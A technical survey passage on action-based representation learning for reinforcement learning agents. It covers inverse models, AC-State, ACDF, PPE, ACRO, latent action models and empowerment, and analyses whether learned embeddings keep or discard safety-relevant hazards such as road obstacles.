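A more revealing comparison is with random features, which come from an encoder that keeps its random starting weights and never trains. Agents using random features outscored the random agent in 70% of the Atari games, and inverse-dynamics embeddings beat random features in only 55%. Untrained networks therefore preserve much of the image, at least in visually simple games, which supports the point that useless features can survive training. Learned features seemed to transfer better. In *Super Mario Bros.*, experience from the first level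 helped on a similar-looking level with either kind of embedding, but it helped on a level with a night-time colour scheme only with the inverse-dynamics embedding. Burda and colleagues caution that this needs testing in more environments.

The information test also explains why their noisy television distracted the agent. One of the agent's actions changed the channel, so a new picture was evidence that the agent had taken that action. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect a change only if the two pictures have different embeddings. If the encoder recorded only which of two equal groups a picture belonged to, a random new picture would fall into the same group half the time, and the inverse model would miss the change. The inverse model can therefore predict the action well only if the embedding distinguishes many pictures, even though the agent can't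 choose which one comes next. The forward model can't predict the next picture either, so the curiosity reward stays high.

### Sensorimotor world models

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 used small networks and mostly games. Researchers still train encoders with one-step action prediction, but they now also use it to build world models, which predict the results of possible actions so that a planner can compare them. Ivashkov and colleagues train the encoder, the forward model and the inverse model together on recorded images and actions. The training data contain no rewards. The combined loss is:

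L = L_fwd + λ · L_inv

Both losses are squared errors, and λ sets the weight of the inverse loss. Both losses change the encoder, unlike in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. With the forward loss alone, an encoder could give every image the same embedding, which would make the next embedding perfectly predictable but useless. The inverse loss prevents this because identical embeddings contain no information about the action.

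To test what such an encoder keeps, the researchers used coloured dots on a white canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. Each embedding had 64 numbers, but when the agent controlled a single dot, nearly all the variation lay along two directions, which matched the dot's horizontal and vertical position. With two independently controlled dots, there were four such directions. When the second dot moved at random instead, there were only two, and the encoder ignored the random dot.

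The researchers then tested the same idea with a triangle that moved and rotated on the canvas. In one version, the recorded actions included movement and rotation. In another, they included only movement, and the triangle rotated at random. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a separate network to redraw the triangle from its embedding. In the first version, the redrawn triangle was sharp and pointed the right way. In the second, it was a blurred blob in the right place, because the embedding did not contain the triangle's direction. When the data contained no actions, the embedding collapsed and even the position was lost. The images were of the same kind throughout, so the difference came from the available actions.

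Ivashkov and colleagues explain that the random dot disappeared because encoding it would raise the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss. The forward model can't predict where the dot will go next, and the dot's position doesn't help to predict the action. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module lacked this active pressure against encoding unpredictable features.

The explanation applies only to features that are hard to predict. A crack in a bridge pier barely changes from one image to the next, so the forward model could predict it almost perfectly. Encoding the crack would add almost nothing to the forward model's loss and would not help predict the action, so neither loss would determine whether the crack stayed in the embedding.

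The combined loss can also penalize encoding a hazard that helps to predict the action. When only the burn mark is visible, encoding the lamp in the one-bit example lowers the inverse loss but raises the forward loss, because the lamp changes at random. Whether the encoder keeps the lamp depends on λ, which Ivashkov and colleagues set separately for each environment, from 0.1 to 30. The value that worked best for one navigation task made planning nearly random on a robot arm task. An encoder could also keep the lamp but encode it on a very small scale. If the two values are +0.1 and −0.1, the forward model's best prediction is 0, and the squared error is only 0.01. The inverse model can still use the sign, but a novelty score based on distance would hardly reflect the difference.

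The method performs well on practical tasks. The researchers compared it with a system that prevents collapse by forcing the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution. The two performed about equally on three two-dimensional tasks. On a task where a robot gripper moves a cube, the action-prediction system succeeded 84% of the time and the other system 59%.

The embedding was weaker at representing an object the agent manipulates, and this weakness matters for hazards. In the Push-T task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. A linear readout of the embedding explained 99% of the variation in the agent's position but only 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for the comparison system. A more flexible readout narrowed the gap in orientation to 88% against 99%. One plausible reason is that the block moves only when the agent touches it, while the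 agent's own movement reveals the action at almost every step. If so, the embedding may poorly represent even an object that the agent can affect, and that the task is about, when that object seldom helps to identify the last action.

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information needed for tasks unrelated to the training actions, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable for a planner whose goals concern things it can move. But if an agent uses the same embedding to decide when to ask for help, the discarded information may include the reason to ask. They also note that their encoder processes single images, so it can't capture speed. The embedding would therefore omit a car's speed and direction even if these helped predict the action.

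### Merging states that the agent controls

One-step prediction can also drop features that the agent does control. Efroni and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a deterministic environment. The inverse model only has to predict the action that took the agent from one observation to the next. If two observations never follow the same earlier observation, this prediction never requires distinguishing them, so the encoder can give them the same embedding without increasing the loss.

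Suppose a car reaches a fork where steering left leads to a coast road and steering right leads to a tunnel. Just after the fork, the embedding has to distinguish the two roads, because the road the car is on reveals which way it steered. A kilometre later, when the car changes lanes, the lane change alone reveals the steering, whichever road the car is on. An encoder can therefore give the left lane of the coast road and the left lane of the tunnel the same embedding, even though the driver chose between the two roads a minute earlier.

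Efroni and colleagues consider an exploration algorithm that learns one way of reaching each distinct embedding. If two states share an embedding, the algorithm can stop after reaching one and never visit the other. They call this over-abstraction. Longer predictions can repair many such cases because the inverse model then has to infer how the car got from the fork to its present position.

Merged states also cause problems for an agent that defers to a mentor. Suppose the tunnel is too low for the vehicle. The mentor would stop on the tunnel road and keep driving on the coast road, but the embedding maps both situations to the same point. An agent that has watched the mentor drive along the coast road would therefore treat the tunnel road as familiar and carry on without asking for help.

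## Predicting actions across several steps

A multi-step inverse model receives two observations k steps apart and predicts the first action taken between them. Given one image taken at the fork and another from a minute later, the model can predict which way the driver steered only if the embedding of the later image distinguishes the coast road from the tunnel.

Longer gaps also help when the image itself displays the last action, as a brake light on the dashboard does. Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, point out that a one-step encoder can read the display and ignore everything else. After several steps, the display shows a more recent action, so it no longer gives the answer away. (If it listed all the recent actions, multi-step models would have the same problem.)

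The drawback is that later actions make it harder to infer the first one. Suppose an agent steps left or right at random along a line. After one step, its position reveals the action. If it is 10 places to the right after 100 steps, it took 55 steps right and 45 left, so the probability that the first step went right is only 55%. On average, the position after 100 steps contains about 0.007 bits of information about the first action, compared with 1 bit after a single step.

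### Predicting the whole path

Efroni and colleagues avoid choosing a gap by predicting the entire path from a fixed starting point. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), keeps a list of action sequences, ideally one for each endogenous state the agent can reach by a given time step. To move on to the next time step, it does the following:

1. It extends every path on the list by every possible action, which gives n candidate paths.
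2. The agent repeatedly picks a candidate at random, follows it without reacting to what it sees, and records the final observation.
3. A classifier learns to predict from the final observation which path the agent followed.
4. The algorithm compares the candidates in pairs and drops one of any two that the classifier can't tell apart.

For example, a robot on an open floor can move north or east, so there are n = 4 candidates for two steps: NN, NE, EN and EE. NE and EN end on the same square. When the classifier sees an image from that square, the best it can do is give NE and EN a probability of 1/2 each. Their probabilities agree on every image, so the algorithm drops one. For two paths that end in different places, the average difference in probability is 2/n, or 0.5. This is above the algorithm's cutoff of 5/(8n), or about 0.16, so it keeps both.

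Ducks on a pond beside the robot don't affect this calculation. The robot commits to a path in advance, so any given arrangement of the ducks is just as likely on one path as on another, and its probability cancels out, as in the one-step case. The coast road and the tunnel stay separate because different paths lead to them.

The number of episodes PPE needs grows roughly with S²A²H, where S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The number of exogenous states doesn't enter the bound. The bound requires every episode to start in almost the same endogenous state and the endogenous dynamics to be almost deterministic. The transition probabilities may deviate from a deterministic model by at most 1/(4SH) in total, which is 1 in 8,000 for 100 endogenous states and 20 steps.

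Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten actions, where one wrong action sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. A similar explorer that used one-step action prediction solved none, because it had trouble separating two of the good states. In a visual grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, PPE made no false mergers once it had 200,000 episodes per time step.

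PPE allows the reward to depend on exogenous features. In that case, Efroni and colleagues use the learned paths only to explore, and a separate algorithm learns a policy from the observations. A feature that PPE discards can therefore still influence the agent's actions, as long as the policy doesn't take PPE's embedding as input.

### AC-State and its assumptions

Few robots can return to the same starting point thousands of times. Lamb and colleagues designed AC-State, short for Agent Control-Endogenous State, to learn from a single uninterrupted run. Its encoder f gives each observation one of a finite number of codes. The inverse model receives the codes of two observations and the gap k, which training draws at random from 1 to a maximum K. The loss is:

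L = −log p̂(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

As with one-step prediction, many encoders minimize this loss, so AC-State looks for the one that uses the fewest codes. In practice, Lamb and colleagues approximate this search with two bottlenecks. The first limits how much information about the image passes through the encoder, and the second replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes.

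The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- There are finitely many endogenous states.
- The endogenous dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same endogenous state always has the same result.
- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other in at most D steps. D is called the diameter.
- The data-collecting policy is exogenous-free and tries every action in every endogenous state.

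Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption rules out continuous control and makes the method impractical for robots that handle several objects. The third rules out environments that are unsafe or allow irreversible changes, such as a robot getting permanently stuck or damaged.

The first part of the proof shows that the exogenous state cancels for any gap k, so an encoder that contains only the endogenous state can reach the lowest loss. The second part is meant to show that merging any two endogenous states would raise the loss.

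Take two different states, u and v, that the agent can reach from the same state in exactly h steps. Suppose some first action can lead to u but not to v in that time. The probability that the agent took this action is then positive if it ended up in u and zero if it ended up in v. An encoder that merges u and v forces the inverse model to make the same prediction for both, which raises the loss. If there is no such action, some first action leaves both u and v reachable, and the same argument applies with h − 1 steps left. When one step is left, u and v must follow from different actions because the dynamics are deterministic. The inverse model therefore has to distinguish u from v for some number of steps between 1 and h.

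Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions in a three-by-three grid. A television, flashing lights, drinking-bird toys and people moved in the background. The arm took random actions for six hours, which produced 14,000 samples. A separate network then tried to predict the arm's true position from the learned code:

| Encoder | Accuracy for the arm's position | Error in the learned dynamics |
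|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |
| One-step action prediction | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| Autoencoder | 20.82% | 82.2% |

The one-step encoder wrongly merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. When the researchers trained a network to redraw the scene from AC-State's codes, the arm appeared in the right place and the television was blank.

AC-State's performance also depends on the number of available codes. One simulation had nine mazes, of which the agent controlled only one, and 68 true positions. With 80 codes, AC-State recovered the dynamics without error, but with 50 it explored only 80.9% of the positions.

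### When D steps are too few

Lamb and colleagues took the diameter D as the longest gap the method needs. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found a mistake in the proof. It needs a state from which the agent can reach u and v in the same number of steps, but the diameter only guarantees paths of at most D steps, which may differ in length.

They call the smallest number that works the witness distance of u and v. It is the smallest k for which some state has a path of exactly k steps to u and another of exactly k steps to v. They show with a graph of four states that it can exceed D. Apart from a possible swap of the names b and d, the moves are:

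- From a, one action (say left) leads to b and the other (right) leads to d.
- From b, either action leads to c.
- From c, either action leads to a.
- From d, either action leads to a.

The longest trip between two states is from b to d by way of c and a, so D is 3. Only the action taken in a makes any difference. The table shows where the agent can be k steps after leaving a:

| k | If it went left | If it went right |
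|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d |
| 2 | c | a |
| 3 | a | b or d |
| 4 | b or d | c or a |

In the first three rows, c and d never appear together. An inverse model given k can therefore predict the action perfectly even if c and d share a code, so AC-State with K = 3 learns three codes instead of four. At k = 4, ending in d means the agent went left and ending in c means it went right, so the encoder has to give them different codes.

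Levine and colleagues prove that a finite witness distance is never more than 2D² + D. For this graph the bound is 21 steps, although 4 are enough. The bound can't be much lower in general, because they also construct graphs on which AC-State fails for any K below roughly D²/2. For a diameter of 20, the safe value would be 820 steps. If information about the first action fades as it does on the random line, less than a thousandth of a bit would remain by then, so a gap that satisfies the theorem may be too long to learn from.

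### Periodic dynamics and ACDF

Sometimes no gap is long enough to make the encoder distinguish every state. Another example from Levine and colleagues works like a tram that leaves a depot on either a left or a right loop. Each loop has two stops, so the tram returns to the depot after three moves. The driver's choice matters only at the depot. One or two moves later, an inverse model can infer the choice from which loop the tram is on. The model is given k, so it doesn't need the encoder to distinguish the first stop from the second. After three moves, the tram is back at the depot whichever loop it took, so the model can no longer infer the choice. AC-State therefore learns three codes (depot, left loop and right loop) instead of one for each of the five positions, however large K is.

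Dynamics like these are periodic, meaning the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some number of steps greater than one. Here that number is three. The agent can't reach the first and second stops from the same state in the same number of steps, so their witness distance is infinite.

The new algorithm, ACDF, adds a forward model to AC-State. The forward model predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and its loss also trains the encoder:

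L_ACDF = L_AC-State + average of −log q̂(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t)

If both stops on the left loop share a code, the same action sometimes leads to "left loop" again and sometimes to "depot". The forward model can't predict which, and this adds 1 bit to its loss for each move from a stop. Giving the stops separate codes removes this extra loss. The sensorimotor world models described earlier also combine forward and inverse losses, but they use single-step prediction and continuous embeddings and have no comparable guarantee.

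Even with a forward model, long gaps are necessary. In the four-state graph, c and d both lead to a, so the next code is perfectly predictable even if c and d share a code. ACDF still needs K = 4 there, and Levine and colleagues construct other graphs on which it fails for any K below about D²/4.

Lamb and colleagues' example of why one-step prediction fails is also periodic. The agent moves one place forward or back around a ring of six positions, and a one-step encoder can merge each position with the one opposite. Longer gaps don't help if the model is given k, the number of steps. Opposite positions are three places apart, so from any start the agent can reach one only in an even number of steps and the other only in an odd number, and k determines which one it reached. Adding a forward model doesn't help either, because the merged positions form a consistent ring of three. ACDF's standard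 permits the merger because the only information lost is whether the number of steps so far is odd or even, which the agent can't influence. But if position 4 were dangerous and position 1 safe, the encoder would still give them the same code.

In tests with images, Levine and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent could use the learned codes to plan. On the nine-maze task, AC-State and ACDF each succeeded in all 20 runs. On a version with periodic dynamics, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19.

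They also say that the failures are "in some sense 'edge cases'". A single endogenous state in which the agent can stay put should be enough for AC-State to succeed with K = D. The robot arm had such states, since it stayed in place when it tried to move off the grid. A car that can stop and wait might have one too. They reply that many real systems can't stay in place forever, and that the forward model can reduce the data needed even when AC-State would eventually succeed.

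### ACRO and recorded data

A finite list of codes doesn't suit a robot whose joints move continuously. ACRO (Agent-Centric Representations for Offline RL), by Islam and colleagues, instead learns a continuous embedding from recorded observations and actions. The inverse model is again trained to predict the first action taken between two observations a random number of steps, k, apart, but there is no bottleneck and the model usually isn't given k. A standard learning algorithm then trains a policy on the frozen embedding.

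The researchers assume that the reward depends only on the endogenous state and the action. They introduce the problem with the example of a robot or car in a busy street, where birds in the sky are irrelevant but people crossing its route are "extremely relevant". Under this assumption, any pedestrian who affects the reward must count as endogenous, like the bystanders discussed earlier.

ACRO averaged 415.8 on a benchmark without added distractors, compared with 288.4 for one-step prediction. It also did better than the other methods when the backgrounds contained changing images, videos or other agents. In small grid worlds where the agent pushed or pulled a block, the embedding contained the block's position as well as the agent's. This is an improvement in principle, because one-step prediction can often ignore the block.

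The benefit of longer gaps depends on who collected the data. Islam and colleagues compared ACRO with three variants on data from a random policy, a policy that was still learning (called medium-replay data) and an expert:

| Variant | Random | Medium-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO, gaps of up to 15 steps | 82.9 | 228.8 | 525.8 |
| One-step gaps only | 94.7 | 241.0 | 187.5 |
| ACRO with k as an extra input | 43.1 | 251.8 | 302.2 |
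| No later observation | 0.5 | 229.4 | 496.8 |

The scores vary a lot between runs, so the small differences mean little. On random data, longer gaps brought no benefit, which is consistent with the random line, where the evidence weakens as the gap grows. On expert data, longer gaps nearly tripled the score, but predicting the expert's action from the current observation did almost as well. Much of the embedding's success on expert data may therefore come from the expert's habits. An expert driver also reacts to traffic, which conflicts with the assumption of an exogenous-free policy.

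### Seeing a wall before reaching it

An agent moving at random rarely travels straight towards a distant wall, so it learns little about the wall from predicting actions between observations many steps apart. If the observations are only a few steps apart, it learns about the wall only once it is next to it. In *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) try to solve this problem with action-bisimulation, which builds a longer-range representation from single-step predictions.

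They first train a one-step encoder, ψ, with a penalty on large embeddings to discourage unnecessary features. They then define a distance between any two observations x and y:

d(x, y) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(x) − ψ(y)‖₁ + c · average over actions of d(x′, y′)

Here x′ and y′ are the observations that follow if the agent takes the same action in both situations. If the outcome is random, the second term compares the two distributions of outcomes. The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A second encoder, φ, learns embeddings whose distances match d. It uses a forward model that predicts the next embedding, so the method never has to predict images.

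Suppose two images differ only in that one has a wall ahead, and the agent would need five moves to get next to it. The wall doesn't change the result of the next move, so ψ is the same for both images. Five moves later, ψ may differ, and the recursion carries that difference back to the present with a weight of (1 − c)c⁵. The two images can therefore get different embeddings before the agent is next to the wall.

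The difference may still be very small. With c = 0.85, the weight is about 44% of its value when the agent is already next to the wall. The average is also over random actions, and with four directions only 1 in 1,024 sequences of five moves follows any particular route. Slower routes add to the difference, but a distant obstacle can still move the embedding by less than a novelty score's threshold ε. Raising c increases the range, though Rudolph and colleagues report that very large values can make the embedding unstable.

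They tested this by adding obstacles around an agent in a grid and measuring how much the embedding changed. The one-step embedding responded only to obstacles right next to the agent, while the action-bisimulation embedding also responded to more distant ones, though less strongly as distance increased. In another test, the agent was confined to a corridor but could see obstacles outside it. These had almost no effect on the embedding. As long as a barrier keeps traffic away from the agent, it is likewise right for the embedding to ignore that traffic.

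Agents that started from the action-bisimulation embedding learned several navigation tasks with less experience than agents that started from one-step or ACRO embeddings. The final scores of action-bisimulation and one-step prediction were much closer. In the grid, they were −14.3 and −12.6 respectively (higher is better), and in a photorealistic house simulator both were about 0.77. ACRO ended at −49.4 in the grid, where the data came from random actions. When videos played in the background, ACRO also placed images with similar backgrounds close together, so its lack of a bottleneck may have let distractors through.

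### What the guarantees cover

In an Ex-BMDP, a hazard that changes the agent's motion has to count as endogenous, like the ice. AC-State also assumes that the endogenous dynamics are deterministic. Since the agent can't influence the hazard, the hazard's current value must then determine its next one. The agent must also be able to reach every endogenous state from every other, so the hazard must eventually return to each of its values. An uncontrollable hazard can meet both requirements only if it repeats a fixed cycle, as a drawbridge that opens on a timetable does.

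Ice that forms unpredictably fails the first condition, and a bridge that collapses for good fails the second. A patch of ice that never melts or moves is a permanent property of one place, so the guarantee covers it through the code for that place, provided the agent drove there during training. PPE doesn't need the second condition because each episode starts afresh, but an uncontrollable hazard would have to behave almost identically in every episode.

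The drawbridge makes the dynamics periodic, and AC-State can fail when dynamics are periodic. ACDF still distinguishes the bridge's two states, because driving forward has different results when the bridge is open and when it is closed, and the forward model can't predict both results from a single code. But if the model includes no collisions, a traffic light on a fixed timer never changes how the car moves, so ACDF's smallest encoder leaves it out.

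Lamb and colleagues discuss a harmless version of this problem. A robot arm can move a red block and a blue one, so the blocks' positions and weights are endogenous, but their colours are not. If the task is to fetch the red block, the endogenous state isn't enough. They argue that in most realistic environments, success or failure affects what happens next. If the robot had to repeat the task until it brought the red block, the colour would become endogenous. The injured person on the shoulder could also become endogenous if driving past later affected the car. But that consequence would have to occur in the training data, and a permanent one, such as taking the car off the road for good, would violate the assumption about the diameter.

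Action-bisimulation doesn't help with the injured person either. Rudolph and colleagues prove that under ideal training on random actions, the embedding contains no information about features that neither affect what the agent controls nor depend on it. They acknowledge that these features can include ones that matter to the reward, such as the location of a goal, so they let later training on the reward modify the encoder. That training can restore information about the goal, but it restores information about a hazard only if the reward depends on the hazard. Action-bisimulation is more likely to capture the wrong-way car, because a crash changes how the agent's car moves, and the embedding can carry that difference back to the moments before impact if the training data includes crashes.

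Like the one-step result, these theorems do not apply to kinds of states that are absent from the data. Levine and colleagues assume a finite number of possible observations because giving the wrong code to an observation that has almost no chance of occurring has almost no effect on the loss. They regard this as a technical limitation, because neural networks can generalize to new images. It is reasonable to expect a network to generalize to a familiar road in new light, but it is not guaranteed to generalize to the first car that crosses the barrier. AC-State's encoder has to give the image of that car a code from its existing list, and the code may be the one for an empty road.

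## How the data-collecting policy changes what is kept

The proofs that exogenous features cancel assume an exogenous-free policy, but competent drivers don't follow one. They brake for stalled cars, slow down in fog and steer around debris. If their driving supplies the training data, a hazard can help predict the action simply because the driver reacted to it.

### A driver who brakes for hazards

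In an Ex-BMDP, most of the factors that contain the exogenous state ξ still cancel out of the Bayes' rule formula for the action. If the policy reacts to ξ, however, its own factor does not:

p(a | x, x′) = π(a | s, ξ) · T(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s, ξ) · T(s′ | s, b)

Suppose a hazard is present half the time, and the driver brakes with probability 0.9 if there is a hazard and 0.1 if there isn't. The driver then brakes half the time overall. If the two images contain no other evidence of braking, the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. Knowing whether there was a hazard reduces it to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Encoding the hazard therefore helps predict the action, even though the hazard has no effect on the car.

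If the change in speed already shows whether the driver braked, the hazard adds no information about braking. In an intermediate case, the images might contain a clue to braking that is right 80% of the time.

| Evidence of braking in the images | Uncertainty without the hazard | Uncertainty with the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| A clue that is right 80% of the time | 0.72 bits | 0.36 bits |
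| Conclusive | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The time between images partly determines which row applies. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, or 2.97 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. An encoder could easily miss a difference of 3 centimetres, so a visible hazard would be useful evidence of braking. After a full second the distances are 30 and 27 metres, and the motion itself is much more informative. Over longer gaps, later braking and accelerating obscure the first action, and the driver's habits become useful evidence again.

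The embedding then contains whatever predicts braking, which can differ from what is dangerous. A flooded lane and a wrong-way car may both make the driver brake, so training doesn't require the encoder to distinguish them. The cracked pier doesn't change how anyone drives, so the recorded actions contain no information about it. A kind of hazard that never appears in the recordings has no effect on the loss, and a rare one has very little. If the hazard in the example appears in one transition in 1,000, encoding it lowers the average loss by about 0.0025 bits instead of 0.53.

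### Demonstrations with a hidden goal

Experts also act for reasons the images don't show. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, trained encoders on demonstrations of many simulated tasks, such as moving objects and opening doors. The data didn't record which task the demonstrator was performing. They then froze each encoder and trained a small policy on top of it with a few demonstrations of one task.

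One-step action prediction was the only training objective that consistently beat learning from scratch. When the training data included the tasks used for testing, it did as well as a policy that received the simulator's true state. Behaviour cloning, which predicts the expert's action from the current observation alone, did much worse when the task couldn't be inferred from that observation.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the gap with an extreme case. Suppose the state is a point on a circle, and the expert's action is that point rotated by an angle that depends on the hidden task. Across all angles, every action is equally likely in every state, so an encoder trained by behaviour cloning can map every observation to zero without losing accuracy.

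Seeing the outcome solves this problem. In their simplified model, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise:

s′ = As + Ba + noise

If the noise is small and different actions have different effects, the two states determine the action regardless of the policy. The model therefore doesn't need to encode why the expert acted. This helps a robot whose next task has a different goal. In driving, the reason for braking adds nothing to the prediction once the two states show the braking.

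The simulator's state consisted of variables such as the positions of the robot, the object and the goal, and the simplified model has no exogenous noise. Recovering that state is therefore weak evidence that an embedding would represent an injured person on the shoulder of a road.

*Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that encoders trained by behaviour cloning or action prediction were promising starting points for driving controllers, and that most of the benefit came from recordings of human drivers, with random roaming doing worse. Perhaps the human drivers' reactions left traces of the traffic in the embedding, but the recordings may also have helped because a good driver sees more ordinary road than a car that wanders at random.

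### Distractors that coincide with actions

The braking calculation also applies to harmless features. Suppose rain makes drivers brake more often and pedestrians beyond the barrier open their umbrellas. Umbrellas then help to predict braking, so encoding the umbrellas lowers the loss unless the embedding already contains the rain. Rain is a confounder, a common cause of two things that don't influence each other.

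*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* tested AC-State with a policy that reacts to noise. An agent moved around a two-dimensional maze while a random number, n, varied independently of it. Each action was a weighted sum of a step towards a fixed goal and a push in a fixed direction whose strength depended on n. When the policy was 95% independent of n, AC-State's embedding encoded little about n. It encoded more at 60% and more still at 20%.

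The paper presents this as a weakness of AC-State, and for a distractor it is one. But the encoder receives no label that distinguishes a distractor from a hazard, so a hazard that influenced the driver as n influenced this agent should survive for the same reason. The result therefore also supports the idea that expert data can preserve hazards. The comparison is optimistic, though, because n influenced the agent throughout the recording, whereas a driver may go months without encountering a wrong-way car.

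### Video without action labels

Most driving video has no record of the pedals and steering wheel. A latent action model is meant to infer the actions from the images. Its inverse model compresses two consecutive frames into a short code, z, and its forward model rebuilds the second frame from the first frame and z. Researchers hope z will correspond to the action, since the first frame already contains most of the scene.

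In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025), Zhang, Pearce and colleagues analysed a linear version of this design. Each observation is the previous one plus a change caused by the action and a change from other sources. If these changes are uncorrelated with the current observation, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. The model can therefore keep the movement of a lorry that fills half the frame and lose a small movement by the agent.

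The data-collecting policy has the opposite effect on z from its effect on action prediction. If an expert always brakes at a certain kind of hazard, the forward model can predict the braking from the hazard in the first frame, so z doesn't need to include the braking. Zhang and colleagues find that such correlations between observations and actions make z less informative about the action, and they suggest collecting data with more random policies.

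An exogenous-free policy doesn't keep exogenous features out of z, because the forward model has to rebuild the whole next frame and z is its only source of information about anything new there. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* proves for the linear case that the best z always depends on the next exogenous state if exogenous changes affect the observation in every direction.

The same paper tested this on Bridge V2, a collection of real robot recordings. Each recording had a second version with the same movement but a different-looking simulated robot. The researchers computed z from a first frame in the original version and a second frame in the altered one. If z had contained only the movement, the forward model would have generated the original robot in its new position, but its output was closer to the altered robot. On a standard measure of image similarity, the match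 with the original next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, while the match with the altered frame was 1.9 decibels worse.

Adding action labels as a training target reduces this leakage. The error in reading the robot hand's movement from z fell from 0.419 to 0.120, where 1 is roughly the error of always guessing the average. Computing z from one version of a scene and using it to rebuild the other version also reduced the error, to 0.359.

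Both remedies work by making z the same whatever the exogenous state. Without them, z may encode a hazard that appears suddenly and takes up enough of the image, but it may also encode a harmless lorry that does the same. The remedies make z less likely to encode either.

### Learning from the agent's own control

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* proposes to stop relying on other people's recordings. The agent collects its own data while maximizing its empowerment, which measures how many different futures it can reliably bring about. Formally, the empowerment of a starting state s₀ is:

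E(s₀) = max over p(z | s₀) of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Here Z is a skill, a policy the agent can choose to run, and S⁺ is a state the agent reaches later. An agent with four skills that each reliably lead to a different place has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two of those skills lead to the same place, its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

During training, a network called the discriminator uses the starting state and a later state to predict which skill the agent used. The agent earns a reward for skills that are easy to identify. The discriminator encodes the two states with separate encoders. The starting encoder groups states with similar possible futures, and the later encoder groups states that the agent reaches in similar ways. For example, if a door is locked or unlocked at random, the agent arrives at it the same way in both cases, so the later encoder can merge them. The starting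 encoder has to separate them because an unlocked door leads to more places.

Suppose an agent has two skills, "drive on" and "stop". A third skill, "stop if someone is lying on the shoulder", produces a mixture of the same two outcomes and makes no new place reachable. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* proves that reacting to features like the person on the shoulder, which the agent can't control and which don't affect anything it does control, never increases empowerment. There is therefore always an optimal set of skills that ignores them.

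To prove that the embeddings drop these features, the paper also assumes that the agent uses the simplest optimal policies and that the encoders keep only what the discriminator needs. Other optimal sets of policies may still react to the features. In experiments that added noise to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and images of a simulated kitchen, the embeddings dropped the noise without any explicit pressure to be simple. In all three, varying the relevant inputs changed the embedding at least about 1,000 times as much as varying the noise, measured by variance. In the maze, this held even when the noise followed patterns that never occurred in training.

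This would remove the umbrellas, but it would also remove the person on the shoulder, who has the same mathematical status. An uncontrollable feature that changes what the agent can do, such as ice, is more likely to be kept. Even so, the paper shows that the two encoders together can miss features relevant to control. Its guarantee for the later encoder requires deterministic dynamics and, for any two states, a starting point from which the agent can reach both in a fixed number of steps.

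### Randomising the actions

A more direct way to break the link between umbrellas and braking is to choose the actions at random. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, use this idea in a method called Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD). It works on observations that are lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and decides which entries the agent's actions can change:

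1. The agent records 80 runs of 200 steps under a probe policy, which combines wave-like actions with a weak response to the state.
2. It records another 80 runs in which every action is random.
3. For each entry in the list, the method measures the average size of the change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every run.
4. A statistical test compares the two sets of runs, with a correction for the number of tests.
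5. The method keeps the entries that differ significantly and hides the rest from the agent.

Replacing the policy does not affect an entry that evolves independently of the actions, even if that entry closely tracked the agent's behaviour under the old policy. The whole procedure takes about 32,000 steps of experience and two or three minutes on one processor core.

The researchers added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to simulated control tasks. They report that agents using IBD matched agents given only the true state in 11 of 12 combinations of task and number of distractors. One of those 11 was a hopping task on which every agent scored close to zero. On a reaching task with 50 distractors, an agent using IBD scored 929, compared with 925 for one given only the true state and 12 for one given everything. Multi-step action prediction selected six entries for this task, two of which were distractors,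 and the agent using them scored 28.

A further test added a hidden process that could push the agent's actions, drive 12 distractors or, like the rain, do both. Methods were compared by F1 score, which is 1 if a method selects exactly the right entries. When the process did neither, multi-step action prediction scored 0.870 and IBD 0.934. When it did both, action prediction fell to 0.733, while IBD scored 0.949. The damage to action prediction varied widely between tasks. The method admitted an average of 8.4 of the 12 confounded distractors on a walking task but none on the reaching task.

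IBD misses entries whose average level depends on the actions but whose step-to-step changes don't. On the reaching task it found none of six such entries, but adding a test of the average level recovered all six. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan also note that random actions on real hardware require a protocol for exploring safely.

IBD's criterion is stricter for hazards than action prediction's, because it keeps an entry only if the actions change it. IBD would therefore drop the map position of a patch of ice, which can help predict actions, but it should keep the car's distance from the ice. The benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because none of its distractors affected the agent's motion or reward.

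Randomising the actions also changes what information ordinary action prediction keeps. In the braking example, a random driver brakes half the time whether or not there is a hazard, so knowing about the hazard doesn't help predict braking, even if the images contain no other evidence of it. This fits the near-chance accuracy that Pendharkar found for a relevant bit after training on random actions.

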